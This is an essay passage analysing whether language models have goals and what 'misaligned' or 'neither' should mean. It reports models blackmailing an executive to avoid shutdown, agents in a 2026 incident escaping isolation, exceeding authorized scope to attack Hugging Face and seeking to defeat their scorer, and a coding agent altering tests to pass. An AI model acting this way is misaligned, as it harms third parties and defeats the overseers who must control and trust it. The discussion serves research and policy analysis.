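Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning requires a system to represent the outcomes of its possible actions and use those representations to choose an action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a search for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model given the task of navigating mazes described in text.

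The model made the best available move 97 percent of the time in mazes 7 squares wide and 79 percent of the time in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which is evidence that the model was not following a simple habit such as "go right". When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

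The researchers then trained a probe to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 percent of the time, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average. About 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe reconstructed. Someone with a goal and an imprecise map would make similar mistakes. Some matches would occur by chance, though, because there are only four possible directions. Another probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

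These results fit agentic planning, but they don't show that the model uses its map. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature without controlling the heating. When the researchers altered the activity in one layer at the points in the text where their probes had read it, the model's choices didn't change. They could change its choices only by altering all the layers at once, at other points.

### Whether long tasks make failures less coherent

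We might expect goals to matter most in long tasks, where a system has to keep choosing actions that serve the same end. Hägele and colleagues asked whether models that fail at hard tasks are consistently pursuing the wrong goal or are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They gave models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

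Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose three heating controllers are meant to bring a room to 20 degrees, and someone tests each one many times.

| Results | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Half 17, half 21 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
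| Half 17, half 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because models reason for longer about hard questions, but longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest.

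They conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and not reflect "pursuit of any stable goal". If they are right, premise 3 could be easier to defend for a long-running agent than for a chat assistant.

The paper drew several criticisms on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a proportion, so a model that makes almost no errors can still score as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by the average length of reasoning, doesn't establish the conclusion. The comparison within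 questions answers part of this objection, but a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The main problem with premise 3 is that variation between runs doesn't show that a single run lacks a goal. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 95 of 100 runs and skillfully fakes the result in the other five. If we count success as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.95, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475. Variance then makes up 95 percent of the error and counts as incoherence, even if every fake was deliberate.

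Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that where such a mismatch exists, consistent error could dominate as models improve.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment, published in June 2025, is a disputed case of goal pursuit. Researchers put language models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

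On one reading, the models wanted to keep running or to finish their assigned work, and chose blackmail as a means. Costa defends a rival reading, that the models continued a story in which blackmail was the likely next event. In control runs of a related scenario with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, models hardly ever misbehaved. This fits the first reading, but the second could also explain it, because removing the threat changes the story.

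Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the model was knowingly acting out a fiction. But it doesn't refute Costa, because a story is also likely to continue with good behavior once its narrator has noticed a test.

A better experiment would keep the story but make the blackmail pointless. The emails could include the affair and the threat of shutdown but make clear that the executive couldn't stop it. A model trying to survive would then have little reason to threaten him, while a model continuing a dramatic story might do it anyway. Both readings can also be right, since a story might lead a model to adopt a character's goal and pursue it for the rest of the run.

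### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain as the continuation of a story, because nobody had written a story for the agents to continue. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises and told them to use only one specified weakness in each target. Many of the exercises were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

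The records show that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent called it malicious and stayed out. Another took part but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. So the agents' remarks about scope and ethics sometimes affected what they did, but METR found this was rare. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

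METR also used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as wanting information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. METR's staff didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

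A mistake the agents made is better evidence of a goal. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises without solving them. According to METR, they could have submitted these answers for a perfect score. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained illegitimately, so they spent days looking for ways to defeat a check that didn't exist. The description "it wants to pass and believes that the scorer will read its records" predicts this behavior, while "it submits whatever earns a high score" doesn't. It is usually hard to infer what a model wants without knowing what it believes, but here the agents had written down the relevant belief.

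Some of their reasoning also resembles Carlsmith's agentic planning. One agent considered an experiment that would have interfered with the scorer. It decided against it after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and carry a risk of perhaps 20 percent or more to its own task.

Exactly what the agents wanted is less clear. A commenter on an investigator's Planned Obsolescence post about the attack suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. That fits the agents' interest in the scorer, but it doesn't explain why some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain the sacrifice. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack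 would help them and hoped only to find something useful. These doubts are about which goal each agent had, and most of them would arise equally for a group of people.

These agents were using real software that often blocked what they tried, and when one approach failed, they looked for another that served the same purpose. Someone could still say that the messages supplied a story, perhaps about a heist, and that each agent continued it. But an author can get a fictional burglar through a door just by writing it, while the continuation that sounds best doesn't always work on real software. Anyone who holds this view would therefore also have to explain why the agents kept finding approaches that worked.

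### Whether "neither" still fits

The table applies three standards of agency to the three kinds of system. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above and are less certain for base models, which none of these experiments tested directly.

| Standard | Base model | Chat assistant | Agent running for hours or days |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supposing that it has a goal improves predictions | Mostly for the characters it writes about | Often, using the goal in the request | Yes, for the Hugging Face agents |
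| It represents outcomes and uses them to choose | Little evidence either way | Some evidence from mazes, but no proof that the representations guide its choices | Strong evidence from reasoning and behavior, but little from internal activity |

Some AI agents have noted that an action was outside their intended scope and then continued. Such a remark doesn't by itself show that a system meets the agency condition, because a base model could write the same sentence as a likely line for a character. The remark is more useful for ruling out an honest mistake, like the one Christiano's assistant made with the apples, because these agents understood the limits of their task well enough to state them. If they had goals, as their behavior suggests, they were misaligned on Christiano's definition.

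Premise 1 requires only that an agent have goals. Defenders of "neither" could still require an agent to have feelings, as Araújo does, and METR's report doesn't show that these agents had any.

They could also say, with some justification, that the agent is something larger than the model. A model stored on a disk does nothing, and each Hugging Face agent consisted of a model, its tools and the software that kept it running. Some projects required the whole group. But if the larger system has the goal, then that system is misaligned, and only a part of it is neither aligned nor misaligned.

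Chat assistants are a more mixed case, because Premise 3 may be true of an assistant in one conversation and false in another. If a user asks for a synonym of "begin", attributing a goal to the assistant explains almost nothing beyond what we can explain by describing it as a device that completes text in a helpful style. If the user asks for a wedding plan and keeps changing the budget, attributing a goal explains much more.

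The agency condition can be true even if premise 3 is false for long-running agents. Defenders of the condition can agree with METR that the attack was a misalignment incident and still call a base model neither aligned nor misaligned.

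## Whether "neither" hides danger

If the agency condition is true, a base language model may well be neither aligned nor misaligned. Critics can object that this is a risky thing to tell people even if it is correct. Someone who hears it might reason like this:

1. The system is neither aligned nor misaligned.
2. So it is not misaligned.
3. So it is safe.

The step from 1 to 2 is valid, since a system that is neither aligned nor misaligned is not misaligned. The step from 2 to 3 assumes that only misaligned systems are dangerous. Few people would defend that assumption, but a company can still build it into its paperwork. Suppose the only question on a release form is whether testers found signs of misalignment. The team responsible for a text predictor enters "not applicable", and a reviewer who sees no problem on the form approves the release.

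This inference is bad however common it is. Researchers could measure how often people draw it by showing them the three verdicts and asking which systems they would allow in a hospital.

### Danger without goals

A thermostat with a broken sensor can make the residents of a care home ill, whether or not it has goals. The inference from "not an agent" to "safe" is more tempting for language models, because their lack of agency can seem to be what makes them safe. AlphaGo picks moves in order to win, and a similar program that acted in the real world would be alarming, but a base model only continues text. We could give it a page with a technical problem and the heading "Solution", and get an answer without running anything that pursues a goal.

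A model with no goals can still give a harmful answer. If the prompt is a question about how to make a virus more contagious, an accurate continuation is a working method, and any goal needed to cause a disaster can come from a reader who uses the method.

A more speculative worry is that "it predicts text" leaves open how the model does so. For example, a program could predict the next move in the written record of a chess game by remembering similar games or by searching for good moves. To predict the writing of people who plan, a very good predictor might have to do something like planning. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't rule this out, since we can also describe that task as a game in which each guess is a move and a correct guess earns a point.

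### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

System safety engineering starts from the idea that we can't judge a part safe or unsafe in isolation. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, pioneered the field. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), she proposed a new model of accidents in the early 2000s because engineers who analyzed systems part by part were missing hazards that software had introduced. In her model, safety emerges from how people, technical parts and their surroundings interact.

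*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how analysts use the model. They first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and search it for paths to a hazard. A hazard is a state that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough.

Suppose a hospital uses a base model to complete medication charts. A doctor types the name of a drug for a six-year-old, and the model continues with the usual adult dose, because most charts in its training data were for adults. The software displays the dose as if the doctor had entered it. The night nurse has thirty patients and doesn't question it, and the hospital no longer asks a pharmacist to check charts because the software passed its tests, so nobody notices the error. The model contributed to this hazard, but so did the screen design, the staffing and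 the decision to stop pharmacist checks. The hospital's managers could have prevented the accident without changing the model.

Dobbe applies this view to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter that draws seven lessons from the field, and again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). In the 2025 paper, he argues that we can understand safety only at the level of a system that includes the model, the software that runs it, and the people who operate it or live with its results. He also distinguishes safety from reliability. The model in the hospital might be very reliable at completing charts the way doctors usually do.

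Dobbe even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That is too strong if it means that the model's properties hardly matter. *From Silos to Systems* takes the more moderate position that work on the model is important but not sufficient.

The evidence for Leveson's approach is better in other fields than in AI. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) reports that industries such as aviation have used it to reduce accident rates significantly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) shows that the approach can identify ways to lose control of a system that includes AI, but it tests only a very simple arrangement and makes no comparison with other methods. *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether the approach will be as useful for AI.

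Agency still matters in this kind of analysis, because a safety analyst needs to know whether a component might look for a way around its controls. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated from one another, and that isolation might have been adequate for programs without goals. The analyst should therefore establish whether a component is an agent, but should analyze it either way.

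### What "neither" is good for

Defenders of "neither" can accept all this and reply that they never meant the label to imply safety. A doctor who tells a patient that a cough isn't bacterial has ruled out antibiotics and has a reason to look for another cause, but hasn't declared the patient healthy.

"Neither" can be useful in the same way. If the hospital's managers call their chart software misaligned, they may look for a hidden motive or pay for training meant to make the model care about patients, while the model still predicts doses from charts that don't include the child's weight. Adding the weight and bringing back the pharmacist would help more. Developers can also make the opposite mistake. If a coding agent changes a test to make its program pass, and its developers treat this purely as a weakness in the test software, they may fix the software and leave the agent looking for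 another way to pass.

This defense works only if the speaker goes on to say what the problem is. If the hospital hears only "neither," it learns just that the problem isn't misalignment, and a busy manager may conclude that there is no problem.

The argument about remedies also doesn't always favor "neither". The search engine that ranks pages by clicks is probably not an agent, but calling it "misaligned" suggests the right remedy, which is to give it a different target. The word is misleading for the chart software because its failure comes from missing information and missing checks.

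### Whether "misaligned" hides the people responsible

Some critics have the opposite concern, that talking about AI systems as if they were agents draws attention away from the people who build and sell them. In *AI and Trust*, a talk from April 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes the trust we place in friends from the trust we place in strangers and services, which depends on laws and technology that make them behave predictably. A passenger can get into a stranger's Uber because the company tracks the trip and the passenger and driver rate each other. Schneier thinks we make a category error when we treat companies as friends, and that we are about to make the same error with AI. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner, and the chatbot's friendly manner would help hide this.

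He argues that AI systems "don't have agency", so laws should restrict the people and companies that control them. He criticizes the EU's AI Act and similar laws for trying to regulate the AI instead.

Calling a system "misaligned" can hide the part people played. "The feed was misaligned" leaves out who chose to rank posts by engagement and whether anyone had warned them. Dobbe makes a related complaint about the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grouped bias, unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions" that can lead to unintended harm. He argues that people shouldn't describe harm as unintended if they could foresee the malfunction.

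Policy labels can have a similar effect. The EU promotes "trustworthy AI" and India "responsible AI", although the documents behind these labels mostly set requirements for people and organizations. Someone who knows only the label may think that the software itself is responsible. Governments could avoid this by calling software reliable or safe, and asking companies to be trustworthy about AI. It isn't known whether the labels mislead the public, but the change would be easy enough that weak evidence might justify it.

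Schneier's criticism of the AI Act is partly unfair, because although the act sorts duties by how AI systems are used, it places them on the companies that provide and deploy those systems. He also uses the vocabulary of agency himself when he calls AI systems "double agents" and asks for AI whose "values and goals are understood". More importantly, he doesn't need to deny that AI systems have agency. As with Melo's similar complaint, people can be responsible for systems that have goals. This matters because Schneier allows that his view of responsibility may not stay true forever.

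Both charges can be true, since "neither" can hide a danger in the system and "misaligned" can hide the people who created it. A company could use both words as excuses, arguing before an accident that its product is just software and can't be misaligned, then blaming a misaligned model afterwards. A fuller description would prevent both excuses: "The company gave its purchasing agent no spending limit, and the agent bought things it knew nobody had asked for."

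Naming everyone involved has its own risk. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post with the same title as one of Leveson's books, quotes her requirement that society distribute responsibility for safety "in an appropriate way". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, warns that responsibility shared among many can end up with nobody. Its participants assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose systems and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. One participant objected that regulators are no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes, and also called the idea a category error.

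### The same weights in different deployments

The numbers inside a trained model, its *weights*, can stay the same while the system around them changes. The table gives the verdicts that would follow from the agency condition for one set of weights in four invented situations.

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Stored on a disk | Neither |
| Completes lines in medication charts | Probably neither |
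| Helps a couple plan a wedding as their budget changes | Aligned or misaligned, if it has a goal |
| Works for two days with a command line, and knowingly breaks a limit on its task to finish it | Misaligned |

A claim that a model is neither aligned nor misaligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's tools, instructions and task. It also needs a date, because a developer can connect a hospital's chart software to its ordering system overnight, and a recommender that retrains on clicks can change without anyone deciding to change it.

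Whatever made the model break its limits was probably in the weights before anyone gave it a command line. One could therefore object that the weights were misaligned all along and the tools only revealed it, just as a land mine is dangerous before anyone steps on it. But the same weights might behave well with different instructions or closer supervision, so there may be no single fault to reveal. It is more accurate to say, "With a command line and a deadline, this model breaks limits on its task." This conditional statement can be true while the model sits on a disk, and it is a much better warning than "neither".

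A developer cannot test every combination of tools and tasks, but it could test the most capable setup it allows customers to build and state which setups it has not tested. This is harder for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls what people attach to it. "Neither" offers little reassurance about such a model, even if it is true on the day of release.

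### How official documents use the word

Official documents mostly use "misaligned" without requiring that the system be an agent. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted a threatening chatbot as misaligned because nobody intended its outputs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists misalignment with human intent and with human values among the tendencies that can make a model risky. It lists goal pursuit as a separate tendency, so it doesn't equate having goals with being misaligned. It also lists access to tools as a separate source of risk, so a model's surroundings matter too.

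In May 2025, Anthropic published a *system card* for Claude Opus 4, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model before release. The card reported an alignment assessment that looked for hidden goals, willingness to sabotage safeguards, and flattery of users. Testers can find a hidden goal only if the model has one, but they can measure flattery without settling whether the model wants anything.

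None of these approaches has a place for "neither". When a model shows no worrying tendency, testers have nothing to report under that heading. Testers who looked hard for hidden goals and found none could therefore leave the same blank as testers who decided the question didn't apply, though only the first blank is some evidence of safety. A form could separate the two cases by requiring testers to give a reason for entering "not applicable" and to say what else could go wrong.

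### What 272 experts thought about AI with its own goals

The survey of 272 experts shows how the dispute over goals can affect estimates of danger. It was a *Delphi study*, in which participants give ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. The experts assessed 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm expected by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in losses.

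One of the risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The organizers asked only people with relevant expertise to rate each risk, and 125 participants claimed expertise in this one. On average, they gave it a 9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce it. That was 8 points below their estimate without such efforts, which was therefore about 17 percent.

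The name of this risk refers to an AI's own goals, but its definition covers AI systems that act in conflict with human goals or values, or with ethical standards. A search engine that ranks results by clicks could fit the definition but not the name. The study's short label for the risk was "AI misalignment".

Some participants denied that AI has goals. One doubted that existing tools were advanced enough to create their own goals, except perhaps in private testing at large companies, and didn't expect companies to release such tools. (An unreleased model can still do harm, as in the Hugging Face attack.) According to an AI-generated summary of the comments that the organizers showed to participants, others considered the risk implausible with current AI designs.

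Another participant replied that this relied on too human an idea of agency. Even if a language model only imitates language, they said, it can carry out actions that nobody intended, which they called "pursuing a goal". As an extreme case, they imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a problem for people. A third participant expected many narrow systems that maximize things like profit or user engagement, and expected these to cause many smaller misalignments. This use of "misalignment" covers systems much like recommenders.

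The average of 9 percent may therefore reflect both whether participants thought AI systems have goals and how much harm they expected the systems to do by acting against people's wishes. Someone who gave a low rating because they thought AI has no goals may still have expected that harm. They could have counted it under another risk, such as unreliable performance, but only if they claimed expertise in that risk too. Without each participant's reasons, we can't tell how much this lowered the average.

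Readers have other reasons not to take the percentages literally. The organizers describe them as summaries of belief and acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Leveson would distrust them because she argues that the probability of an accident is unknowable and that analysts should look for paths to hazards instead.

The participants put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities higher, at 21.5 percent without new efforts to prevent it. The study defines that risk to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures in the AI, so an expert who thinks that no AI system has goals could still consider such a catastrophe very likely.
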